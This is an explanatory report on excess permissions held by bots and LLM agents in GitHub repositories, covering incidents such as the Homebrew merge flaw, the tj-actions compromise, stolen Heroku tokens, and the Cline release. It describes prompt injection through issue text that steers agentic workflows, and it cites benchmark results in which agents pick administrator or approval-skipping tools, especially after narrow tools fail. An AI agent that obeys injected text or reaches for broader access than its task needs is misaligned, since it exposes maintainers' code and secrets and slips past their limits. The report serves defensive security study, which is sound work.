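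The stale bot deals with pull requests that nobody is working on. After a set period of inactivity, it posts a warning and adds a label, and if nothing happens, it closes the pull request. Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, studied 20 large open-source projects for a year before and a year after each adopted it. They modelled each monthly outcome, such as the number of active contributors, as:

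Outcome = a + b × month + c × adopted + d × months since adoption

"Adopted" is 0 before the project starts using the bot and 1 afterwards. The value of c shows any sudden jump at adoption, and d shows any change in the trend. The model also accounts for differences between projects, such as their age and number of maintainers. Setting c and d to zero continues the old trend, which estimates what would have happened without the bot.

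By this estimate, projects closed 15% more pull requests than expected in the first month, as the bot cleared the backlog. By the end of the year, they had closed 10% fewer than expected and merged 24% fewer. Merged pull requests got their first review 21% sooner. But projects had 14% fewer active contributors each month than expected from the old trend, although the number was still growing, more slowly than before.

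The bot may have driven people away, especially since it tended to act on newcomers' pull requests. But the study has no comparison group, and a fast-growing project may slow down anyway. The share of open pull requests the bot acted on each month ranged from 2.9% to 70.8% across projects. Comparing these projects would be a useful test, because if the bot does drive people away, the shortfall should be largest where it was most active.

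Write access to pull requests lets a bot both label and close them, so a maintainer can't use GitHub's permissions to allow one without the other. The software collection nixpkgs set this limit in the bot's own settings, which let it post warnings but never close anything.

### A flawed rule with the power to merge

One developer told He and colleagues that 99.99% of Dependabot's pull requests merged automatically once the tests passed, so people almost never needed to look at them. In such a project, the merging rule replaces a reviewer, and a mistake in the rule can let harmful code through.

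Homebrew, a program for installing software, mainly on Macs, had a mistake of this kind. For each application, Homebrew keeps a file called a cask, with instructions for downloading and installing it. Most updates change only the version number, so Homebrew had automated them with two actions. One checked that a pull request changed nothing else and approved it, and the other merged whatever the first had approved.

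Homebrew's *Security Incident Disclosure* (2021) explains that the first action relied on a faulty component to read the changes. An outsider could write a pull request so that the component missed some of the lines. The first action would then approve the pull request as a simple version update, and the second would merge it. People who installed the application could have ended up running the outsider's code.

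A security researcher reported the flaw in April 2021 and, with Homebrew's permission, demonstrated it by making a harmless change to one cask. Homebrew reversed the change and told users they didn't need to do anything. The flaw put many people at risk, but it did no known damage, and Homebrew reported no other affected casks.

An audit that compared permissions with duties would have found nothing wrong with the merging bot's write access to code, because the bot's job was to merge changes. GitHub has no permission that covers only the version number in a file, so only the flawed check limited what the bot would merge.

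Homebrew responded by removing both actions and the bots' ability to commit to the cask repositories, and it required a maintainer to review every change there. These reviews took people's time, and Homebrew said it would train more maintainers to help. The project's *Software Supply Chain Security* now states that a human maintainer reviews and merges every change to any of its repositories.

### Outsiders who borrow a workflow's authority

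At Homebrew, an outsider could have deceived a bot about what a change contained. Outsiders can also get a workflow to use its authority for them by supplying the text or code it processes, which makes the workflow a confused deputy. Public repositories are vulnerable to this because anyone can propose a change, and many workflows run as soon as someone does.

Koishybayev and colleagues found that pull requests could start 32.8% of the workflows in their sample, and that 23.7% also ran code from the repository, so a pull request could change what they executed. When the pull request comes from a fork, GitHub by default withholds secrets from the workflow and gives it a read-only token. An outsider's code can therefore run without having enough authority to take over the repository.

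A different trigger, "pull_request_target", gives the workflow access to the repository's secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork. Koishybayev and colleagues found it in 8,874 workflows, or about 2%. The share of workflows an outsider could exploit may be lower or higher than that. Many of the 8,874 may be safe, because a workflow that only adds a label has no reason to run the outsider's code. Workflows without this trigger may also be unsafe. For example, when the researchers collected their data, a comment on an issue could start a workflow that had write access by default.

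Koishybayev and colleagues document a case in which attackers used GitHub's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers opened pull requests that added new workflows to other people's projects, and GitHub ran these before anyone had reviewed them. GitHub now waits for someone with write access to approve a first-time contributor's workflow before running it. The researchers point out that this doesn't stop someone who has already had a genuine contribution accepted.

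A read-only token wouldn't have prevented the mining, because the attackers wanted the machine and didn't need to change the repository. Limiting permissions matters more when an outsider reaches a job with secrets or write access. If the job can only label pull requests, the outsider may be able to add misleading labels but can't push code or steal a publishing key. If the job publishes packages, the outsider could do serious damage even with the minimum permissions.

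### A compromised action in thousands of projects

Sharing actions lets one compromise reach many projects. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that lists which files a change affects. They redirected its existing version labels to malicious code, so projects that used those labels ran it without updating anything. The code collected secrets from the job and printed them in the workflow's log, where anyone could read them if the project's logs were public.

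GitHub's advisory, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, says the attack affected more than 23,000 repositories. But according to Unit 42 (2025), Palo Alto Networks' research group, that is how many repositories used the action. Many of them may not have run it during the day or so when it was malicious, and some had private logs.

Only a small share of the repositories using the action leaked anything. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Critical GitHub Attack* (2025) cited an estimate of 218, which would be just under 1%. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack compromises popular GitHub Action used by over 23,000 organizations* (2025) reported dozens of confirmed leaks in the first days.

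The number of projects that suffered further harm is unknown. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* quotes a finding that there was no evidence of the code sending the secrets to another server, but a thief could still have read them in a public log.

According to BeyondMachines, one of the action's maintainers traced the attack to a stolen credential for the project's bot account, which had privileged access to the repository. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) that an earlier compromise of another action may have made the attack possible. Both accounts could be right if the other action leaked the bot's credential. It's unclear whether the bot needed all the access it had.

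Restricting the GITHUB_TOKEN would have done little to protect the projects that used the action. A read-only token could have stopped the malicious code from changing the repository, but not from taking other secrets. CISA lists cloud access keys, personal access tokens, keys for publishing packages and private encryption keys among those at risk. Unlike a GITHUB_TOKEN, some of these can stay valid for years.

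The action didn't need any of those secrets. Koishybayev and colleagues had shown in 2022 that every step in a workflow could read all the secrets the workflow used, even those the workflow's author had passed only to another step. Least privilege for each step would therefore have prevented most of the leaks, but GitHub didn't offer it. Projects could still have kept their publishing keys in a separate workflow or used keys with fewer permissions. They could also have pinned the action to an exact version, which the attackers couldn't redirect. Fewer than 2% of the repositories in the 2022 study's sample followed GitHub's advice to do this.

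### Stolen tokens from Heroku and Travis CI

Heroku runs web applications for its customers, and Travis CI builds and tests code. Both connected to customers' GitHub repositories through OAuth apps. In April 2022, an attacker used stolen tokens from both services to download private code.

Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* (2022) says the attacker got into a machine account, an account that belongs to a program, through an archived private repository. On April 7, the attacker used a token for that account to download the GitHub tokens that Heroku had stored for its customers. Developers archive repositories when they stop working on them, so they may have forgotten to revoke this access. Heroku doesn't say whether the account still needed it.

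GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) implies that the attack exposed many more people than it harmed, though it doesn't say how many had authorised the apps. For most people who had, the attacker only listed the organisations they belonged to. The attacker then picked targets, listed their private repositories and downloaded some of them. Dozens of organisations had private code downloaded.

One victim was GitHub's npm, the main service for publishing JavaScript packages. Its private repositories contained a key to its cloud storage, so an attacker who could read the code could also copy stored data. GitHub first judged that the attacker had not obtained any user account data. Six weeks later, its *npm security update* (2022) reported that the attacker had taken names, email addresses and scrambled passwords for about 100,000 users from an old archive. The attacker also took private packages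 from two organisations. GitHub found no sign that anyone had altered a published package.

In *Plans to Re-enable the GitHub Integration* (2022), Heroku confirmed that it had been requesting the "repo" scope, which includes write access to code. But the harm GitHub reported came from an attacker downloading repositories, which requires only read access. Tokens without write access would have prevented tampering but not these downloads.

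Limiting each token to chosen repositories would have helped more. A customer who used Heroku for one application had given it access to every private repository they could reach. OAuth scopes don't allow access to be limited to particular repositories, but GitHub Apps do. In June 2026, four years after the theft, Heroku began offering Enterprise customers a connection through a GitHub App.

Removing unused access would have helped too. After the attack, GitHub advised users to review the apps they had authorised and remove any they no longer needed. A user who had stopped using Heroku but never revoked its access was at risk for no benefit, which is permission creep in the strict sense. GitHub doesn't report how many victims had done this.

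In an earlier incident, a Homebrew token had extra permissions for a limited time. According to Homebrew's *Security Incident Disclosure* (2018), GitHub found that nobody had used the token to push code to Homebrew's two main repositories during that period. Homebrew then asked all its maintainers to review their personal access tokens and remove those they didn't need.

### One key for a million repositories

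CodeRabbit uses AI to review pull requests. In January 2025, researchers from Kudelski Security told CodeRabbit that they had found a way into its systems. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* explains that CodeRabbit was running RuboCop, a code checker, outside the isolated environment meant to contain it. RuboCop doesn't use a language model, so a bot without AI could have failed in the same way.

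The flaw gave the researchers CodeRabbit's private GitHub key, according to Conference Intel's *Hack to the Future* (2025), a summary of their conference talk. A GitHub App uses its private key to request access tokens that expire after an hour. Anyone with the key can keep requesting new tokens until the company replaces it, so the short expiry offers little protection if the key is stolen.

Kudelski Security's *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* puts the number of repositories that could have been changed at one million. The figure seems to come from CodeRabbit's website, which advertised a million repositories under review and described the app as the most installed of its kind on GitHub and GitLab. If the million included GitLab projects, the GitHub key would have given access to fewer. The figure counts repositories that could have been accessed. CodeRabbit says it fixed the problem within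 hours and found no evidence of unauthorised access by anyone other than the researchers.

Customers chose which repositories CodeRabbit could scan, but ReversingLabs reports that installing the app gave it write access to them. A tool that only comments on pull requests needs to read the code but not change it. With only those permissions, someone who stole the app's credentials could still have read private code and posted comments, but could not have inserted malicious code. Features that commit fixes would need write access to code, but perhaps only in the repositories that use them.

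Even with the narrowest permissions, a single key would have given a great deal of access. A maintainer who installs an app decides whether to give it access to only a few repositories, and cannot control how many others depend on the same company keeping its key safe.

### Would least privilege have helped?

The last column of the table is a judgement about what would probably have happened with narrower permissions, since nobody has tested this. The security cases are only those that somebody discovered and published, so the table can't show which causes are most common.

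| Failure and cause | Permission involved | Harm | Would least privilege have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenkeeper: blamed updates for unrelated test failures | Write access to code and issues | Wasted attention | No, the bot needed both |
| Dependabot: too many pull requests for some projects | Opening pull requests | Wasted attention; some projects left | No, settings help more |
| Stale bot: closed inactive pull requests | Write access to pull requests | Possibly fewer contributors | No, the same permission covers warning and closing |
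| Homebrew, 2021: flawed check before an automatic merge | Write access to code | One harmless test change | Not while the bot's job was to merge |
| Cryptocurrency mining: outsiders' workflows ran without review | Use of GitHub's machines | Stolen computing time | No, the attackers didn't need access to the repository |
| tj-actions, 2025: stolen bot credential, then a malicious action | The bot's access to the action; the action's access to secrets | Over 23,000 repositories used the action; an estimated 218 leaked secrets; later misuse unknown | Yes, if each step could read only the secrets it needed; a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN alone would have helped little |
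| Heroku and Travis CI, 2022: stolen OAuth tokens | Read and write access to every repository the user could reach | Dozens of organisations lost private code; npm also lost user data | Yes, mainly by limiting tokens to chosen repositories and removing unused access |
| CodeRabbit, 2025: code checker outside its isolated environment | Write access to customers' repositories through one key | Up to a million repositories exposed; no known harm beyond the researchers' test | Partly, by preventing changes to code but not the reading of private code |

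## What LLM agents are allowed to do in repositories

An outsider has to find a flaw in an ordinary workflow's code or settings to misuse it. If the workflow runs a language model, the outsider can also try prompt injection, which means writing instructions into text the model will read, such as an issue title. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so an agent that reads issues there can become a confused deputy.

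### Workflows that outsiders could steer

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for this weakness in 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. They built a tool that traces text from places where outsiders can write to places where it could have an effect. The text might reach an agent with its own tools, or a model that only returns an answer, which a later step uses, for example, to choose labels. The tool discards cases where the workflow effectively limits who can trigger the model.

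The tool flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 496 as exploitable, or 3.7% of all workflows analyzed. Some of these may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because the workflow no longer runs successfully. In 79% of the confirmed cases, an outsider could influence changes on GitHub itself, such as labels, comments and edits. In 62%, an outsider could influence commands or other tools.

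Of the 496 workflows, 393 didn't run an LLM agent. They called the model through GitHub's ai-inference, an action that sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer. In the other 103, outsiders' text reached an agent with its own tools. At least about 6,800 workflows overall used such an agent, so outsiders' text reached the agent in at most about 1.5% of them.

Wang and colleagues also found that, of 1,033 actions listed as AI-assisted, only 21 (2%) let a workflow's author control who may trigger the model. This figure overstates the gap, because 301 of the actions don't use a language model and only 160 run agents. The most popular action, Anthropic's claude-code-action, has such a control and appears in 39% of the workflows. The table compares the number of confirmed cases with the number of workflows that use each action.

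| Action | Control over who triggers it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference (plain model call) | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two actions with a control have by far the lowest rates, and the control probably deserves some of the credit. Outsiders' text had a route to a model in 881 workflows. In 335 of those, a control in the action blocked it, while only 56 had an effective check that the workflow's author had added. (Some had both.)

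But projects also use these actions for different jobs. Several of the ai-inference workflows summarised new issues, which is of little use unless any user can trigger it. Seven of the 26 workflows whose maintainers responded to the researchers were named summary.yml, so some may be copies of one template. Workflow authors can also switch a control off. OpenAI's own workflow for labelling Codex issues let every GitHub user trigger the agent.

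The true share of exploitable workflows may be higher than 3.7%, because a tool that reads files without running them finds only the routes it is built to follow. It needs information about which of an action's inputs go to a model, and new actions keep appearing. It can also fail to trace text that passes through several scripts, or through a command the workflow builds as it runs.

To see what their tool had missed, the researchers sampled 100 alerts from each of four other scanners, using only alerts their own tool had not raised. Of these 400 alerts, 13 were real. The four scanners raised about 6,000 alerts, many of them probably duplicates. If the same rate held for the rest, including the missed cases would bring the share to roughly 4% or 5%.

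Even that estimate leaves out text that an agent fetches itself. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it read the issue through a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's text out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads it, and a scanner that checks workflow files would have trouble detecting that.

None of these figures measures excess permissions, because an outsider can also misuse access that a workflow needs.

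### The Cline release

In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, added a workflow that used Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues in its repository. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that on February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's computer. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. It found no malicious code in the release and says its code editor extensions were never affected.

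According to the AI Incident Database entry, the intruder reportedly obtained the publishing credentials through prompt injection in the triage workflow, combined with a weakness involving files that GitHub Actions stores for later runs. Anyone could start the agent by opening an issue. Willison says Cline had allowed the agent to run shell commands and write files. Sorting issues takes a few specific commands at most, so from the start the agent had more access than it needed.

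Willison also notes that the triage workflow didn't have the secrets Cline used to publish releases, so someone who checked only its secrets would have found little to worry about. An auditor would have had to check the agent's tools as well, and anything the workflow shared with the release process.

Removing the agent didn't end the danger, because a publishing token was still valid. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that Cline deleted the vulnerable workflows on February 9, about half an hour after a security researcher published the flaw. The unauthorised release came eight days later. Cline then revoked the token, and the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that it also changed how it publishes releases.

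A bot that added labels by matching keywords couldn't have been prompted to run a command. The rest of the incident resembles the earlier thefts from bots, in which a credential stayed valid longer than it should have.

### Where projects write down what agents may do

In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for coding agents. Only 31 of these (0.5%) declared permissions, compared with about 33% of workflow files. The workflow figure is plausible, since it is not far above what Huang and Lin found in 2024. Madatha calls the comparison only indicative, because the program that searched for permissions was fragile. Madatha, who works for an IT company, was also presenting a tool that adds the missing declarations.

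The bigger problem is that the two kinds of file do different jobs. GitHub enforces the "permissions" key in a workflow file, whereas most agent configuration files contain instructions for a model to interpret. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and several agents read AGENTS.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found at least one of these two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. The rules in them mostly covered code conventions, how to build the project and how the agent should work. Some of the formats in Madatha's survey have no way to declare permissions at all, so a missing declaration is not evidence of how careful the maintainer was.

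Claude Code's permissions are in separate settings files. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes three kinds of rule in these files: a "deny" rule blocks an action, an "ask" rule makes the agent request approval, and an "allow" rule lets the action go ahead. The program checks them in that order, so a broad "deny" overrides a narrow "allow". A team can share its rules through the repository, but each user's saved approvals stay in a local file on that user's computer, so a survey of public repositories can't include them.

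A project's CLAUDE.md can therefore omit permissions even when its agent is tightly restricted, or contain a page of prohibitions that nothing enforces. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied the second possibility in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A language model identified 870 security rules in these files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample.

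Only 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. A "deny" rule can enforce "never run npm publish" because the program can recognise that command, but no built-in control can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs" because somebody has to judge what counts as a secret. The method found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files, so the percentages cover only those. Yan measured whether a control existed, not whether the developer had turned it on.

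Written rules can still influence an agent. Yan cites a finding that removing one sentence about the permitted scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. But a model has to interpret such a rule each time, and text from an outsider may contradict it.

GitHub Agentic Workflows allows a fairer comparison with ordinary workflows because each file has a header that sets permissions and tools, followed by the agent's instructions. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, collected 1,248 of these files from 276 repositories. They labelled the instructions in a sample of the files by hand, and only 9.4% addressed prompt injection. The other 90.6% aren't necessarily unsafe, because the labels covered only the instructions, and the header may impose limits that the agent can't bypass.

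One file in the collection, from the KubeStellar project, shows how narrow such limits can be. When someone assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot, the agent adds two labels. The file's header gives it write access to issues and lets it add at most three labels. The permissions an agent like this needs are almost as easy to list as a bot's.

### Choosing a broad tool when a narrow one would do

An agent with more access than its task requires might not use the extra access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as coding, databases and healthcare. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three narrow and three with broader powers, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task on its own.

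The experimenters also sometimes made the narrow tools fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The agent had up to five turns. It counted as over-privileged if it used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones available. The overall rates in this table combine the results for five types of risk.

| Model | All scenarios | Coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 66% |
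| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 52% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 43% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 27% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 32% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 13% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 6% |

The two small models at the top did worst, but size doesn't explain everything. Qwen3.5-397B is many times larger than Qwen3-8B and still chose a broad tool in a third of the scenarios. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

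Failures had a large effect on whether GPT-5.2 used a broad tool. Of the 53 scenarios in which it used one, it did so immediately in only five, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Administrator access doesn't fix a dropped connection, though a person might also try it after two failures. A test in which everything works may therefore not show how an agent in a repository behaves when tools fail.

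Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of broad tools. After such training, a small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a Ministral model, the use of broad tools fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes some sense, because the tasks weren't harmful. The model was allowed to use all six tools and only had to prefer the narrower one. Instructing agents to prefer narrower tools reduced their use of broad ones, but less so once tools began to fail.

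These rates come from a simulation with interchangeable tools, which is simpler than real work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) points out that an agent often needs several tools together and that a task may legitimately require changing files or contacting an outside service.

A model may also show much less restraint when extra access would make its job easier than when the access is useless to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a broad tool in only 3% of these scenarios, where the broad tool did nothing that a narrow one couldn't do. It often overstepped in the tests by Cao and colleagues, where the forbidden route was a shortcut. Comparing the two studies can't settle whether this explains the difference, because their tasks differ in many other ways.

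Tu and Tu also describe FORTIS, a test of ten models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It checks whether a model picks the least powerful "skill" (a packaged procedure for a type of task) that can do the job, and whether it stays within that skill's authority. The models often failed, and they made more errors when a request was incomplete or stressed convenience. Such requests are common in software projects, where an issue may contain little more than a report that something is broken.

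### Can models judge which permissions a task needs?

If agents could work out which permissions a task requires, a maintainer could have the agent list them before each task and grant only those. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can, using a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks called AuthBench. Before each task, the model sees the instructions and the computer's files and must list which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and the benchmark checks whether the task still works under the model's list and whether an attack would succeed.

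Leading models often left out permissions the task needed while also including others that it didn't use or that exposed sensitive files. Making a model more cautious across the board would therefore remove some of the unneeded permissions but probably break more tasks.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. It made each model more consistent in its own type of mistake. Some settled on broad lists that left sensitive files exposed, and others on lists so tight that tasks failed.

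Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first imagined carrying out the task and listed everything it might need, then questioned each entry. This reduced successful attacks for every model tested. For models that had been too strict, it also raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from asking for a list that is both complete and short in a single answer.

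The question also comes up when an agent delegates work to other agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a task in which a main agent had to judge a reported boundary change from satellite images, survey data and legal documents. An ordinary model gave each assistant agent a whole folder and three tools for searching and reading it. A version trained to grant less access gave the legal assistant one document and one tool. The trained version completed all five rounds of the task, while the ordinary model completed four. The researchers picked this one example to illustrate the difference, but it does show that broad access isn't always necessary to complete the work.

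### Why an agent's needs are hard to list in advance

A bot's code contains every path the bot can take, so a careful reader can list every permission it could require. An agent's code mostly passes the model's decisions on to its tools, so reading it shows only what the tools can do, which is usually far more than any one task requires. Records of past runs don't show which permissions the agent will need either, because it may act differently next time.

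Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to deal with a failing test. What the agent needs depends on what it finds.

| What the agent finds | Write access needed |
|---|---|
| A mistake in the code | Contents |
| A temporary network fault, so the test should run again | Actions |
| An outdated action in a workflow file | Contents and workflows |
| A question that only another maintainer can answer | Issues |

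Neither the maintainer nor the agent knows which row applies until the agent has read the logs. Let R(i) be the set of permissions that route i requires. To make sure that the agent can finish whichever of n routes turns out to be right, the maintainer has to grant all of them together. If the agent then takes route i, the excess on that run is:

E = (R(1) ∪ R(2) ∪ … ∪ R(n)) − R(i)

The agent in the example holds four write permissions. It needs each of them sometimes, but leaves two or three unused every time. The maintainer could remove the excess by granting permissions only after the agent has found the cause, but then a person or a program has to approve the request, and people approve nearly all such requests.

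The table also simplifies by assuming that the maintainer can list the routes. An agent may find one that nobody thought of, such as replacing the library that causes the failure, or deleting the test, which the maintainer probably doesn't want. If "needed" meant whatever the chosen route requires, no permission the agent used would ever count as excess. "Needed" therefore has to mean the smallest set of permissions that would do the job acceptably, and people have to decide what is acceptable.

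The smallest set of permissions an agent needs can also change during a task. In the scenarios by Yang and colleagues, using a broad tool counted as excessive only if the agent had not yet tried a narrower one. Tu and Tu write that least privilege has to apply again each time the model chooses a command or target, or decides to retry.

Existing permissions are too coarse to limit an agent to the task a user requested. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, notes that systems like OAuth authorise a type of operation, such as transferring money, rather than the particular transfer the user asked for. GitHub's permission to write to repository contents is similarly broad.

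Developers are tempted to give agents broad permissions at the start because agents are valuable for their flexibility, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), whose main example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, likewise argues that a useful agent needs authority that can change. Strict limits can have drawbacks. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under security policies like those companies use and found that the effect on performance and cost varied by model.

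LLM agents differ from bots in degree, and how open-ended the task is matters more than whether it uses a language model. KubeStellar's labelling agent has a tiny, fixed job, while some conventional automation, such as the changed-files action, has varying needs.

Even a well-defined task may change, because people can alter an agent's duties by editing a paragraph. Of the agentic workflow files that Khelifi and colleagues could follow for at least 120 days, 78.2% were still receiving edits in the fourth month. In the repository for Microsoft's .NET runtime, one agent looks for failing tests, a second tries to fix them, and a third proposes changes to the instructions of the other two. After maintainers rejected an attempted fix to a cryptography test, the third agent proposed a rule to leave such cases to the people responsible for that code, and maintainers reviewed and merged it. An edit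 like this can reduce what an agent needs to do without changing its permissions.

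## What the findings on bots predict about over-privileged agents

Researchers have measured excess permissions far more thoroughly in conventional workflows than in LLM agents. The findings on bots are still useful for predicting what will happen with agents, provided that people give agents too much access for the same reasons. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents get their authority through the same credentials as bots.
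2. Bots had excess permissions because of default settings, coarse permissions, one-time approvals and the cost of removing access. None of these causes depends on how a bot works.
3. The same causes still exist for agents.

If all three are true, agents will tend to hold excess permissions unless defaults and permissions change.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* comes closest to making this comparison. Before turning to agents, it cites evidence that least privilege is rare in practice, including one vendor's finding that the cloud accounts it analyzed used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites the 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows, which doesn't apply to agents because it mostly reflects an old default. In *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, Zhang and Sun (2026) describe bots as automating predefined tasks and propose that agents do more, by extracting the ideas behind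 an outside contribution and rewriting the code inside the project. Neither paper tests whether the causes of excess permissions in bots also apply to agents, so the argument and predictions below are inferences.

Part of the conclusion doesn't depend on evidence from bots, because a fixed set of permissions that covers several kinds of task gives most of those tasks more access than they need. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with a classic token that has the "repo" scope. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. The bot studies add evidence about permissions that no task needs, and about why people leave them in place.

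### Do agents get the same credentials?

In repositories, AI agents mostly get access the same way bots do. Agents in workflows use the GITHUB_TOKEN, CodeRabbit uses a GitHub App, and the assistant in the example uses a personal access token. Some agents get more access than a bot normally would, as when Amazon's Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access.

But many agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and outside services they can reach. The sandbox protects the machine, but much of what a maintainer wants to protect is on GitHub's servers. If the sandbox contains a token with write access and lets the agent contact GitHub, the agent can still push code.

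*GitInject* (2026), which tests prompt injection against workflows that run agents, identifies two settings that determine whether a successful injection can reach a credential: whether the step that copies the code leaves a token in the working folder, and which commands the agent may run. In one tested configuration, Cline's agent had a token in the folder and no limits on its commands. Isolation didn't protect conventional workflows either. The malicious version of changed-files collected secrets even though GitHub runs each job on a temporary machine.

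Sandboxes can also make people less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 82% were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Granting it more readily makes sense if the sandbox blocks the harm the permission could cause, but not if the agent is asking for access to something outside the sandbox.

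Short-lived credentials don't prevent permissions from building up. Bots already used them, and each new token normally comes with the same permissions as the last. An attacker may also need only a few minutes. *Granite* describes attacks in 2026 in which malicious packages took the token of the job they were running in and used its write access to save stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out another limit of expiry, which is that whatever an agent has read stays in its context, the text the model works from, after the permission to read it has gone.

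### Did the causes depend on how bots work?

Defaults and coarse permissions are the same for AI agents as for earlier bots. GitHub gives a job's token the same default access whether the job runs a spelling checker or a language model, and every step in the job shares its permissions. Approval of an app's permissions also lasts until someone withdraws it, whatever kind of program the app runs.

The difficulty of removing access does depend on the program, because a maintainer has to work out what access it needs. This is harder for an agent, whose needs vary with what it finds, so the maintainer has more reason to worry about breaking something. The second premise is therefore too strong, but correcting it gives more reason to expect agents to have excess access.

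On the other hand, mistakes in trimming permissions may be easier to fix with an agent. A bot that lacks a permission often fails, and someone has to read the logs. An agent can explain which permission it lacked and why it wanted it, so a maintainer could start with very little access and add more on request. How often maintainers do this is unknown. The agent might also look for another way to do the task instead of reporting the problem, as GPT-5.2 often did when narrow tools failed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also warns that individually reasonable additions can add up to too much access.

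### Do the same causes still exist?

Some causes of excess permissions are weaker than they were. GitHub Agentic Workflows gives agents read access by default, and workflow tokens in new organisations have been read-only by default since 2023. If other vendors did the same, agents might end up with fewer unneeded permissions than bots had.

Prompts that ask for permission at run time could also help, because the user approves each action instead of granting access once. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, though, only 48% of respondents said they read the requests carefully. About a third had become less careful over time, and 21% approved by default. People may not like to admit carelessness, so it could be more common than reported. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, so prompts may work reasonably well if they are rare and concern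 something important.

Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it did. Participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, which postponed the decisions until run time, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Prompts also don't help much when nobody is there to answer them, for example when a stranger's issue starts an agent at night.

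Agents may attract more scrutiny than bots did. Zhang and Sun note that a major code-hosting platform now lets projects turn off pull requests or limit how many an outsider can have open at once. But this scrutiny covers incoming code, and a maintainer can read every line of an agent's pull request without checking what the agent's token permits. Many projects also lack a private way to receive security reports. When Wang and colleagues chose 187 newly discovered vulnerabilities in AI workflows to report first, 102 of the repositories had no private reporting channel.

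The argument therefore gives good reason to expect agents to have excess permissions, but less reason to expect those permissions to grow, because most of the bot studies measured permissions only once.

### Defaults will matter more than skill

If the argument is right, differences in excess permissions between projects should depend more on the agent's default settings than on the maintainers' security skills. When GitHub gave workflow tokens write access to the repository by default, nearly every token had it, and Huang and Lin found that maintainers were slow to start declaring permissions.

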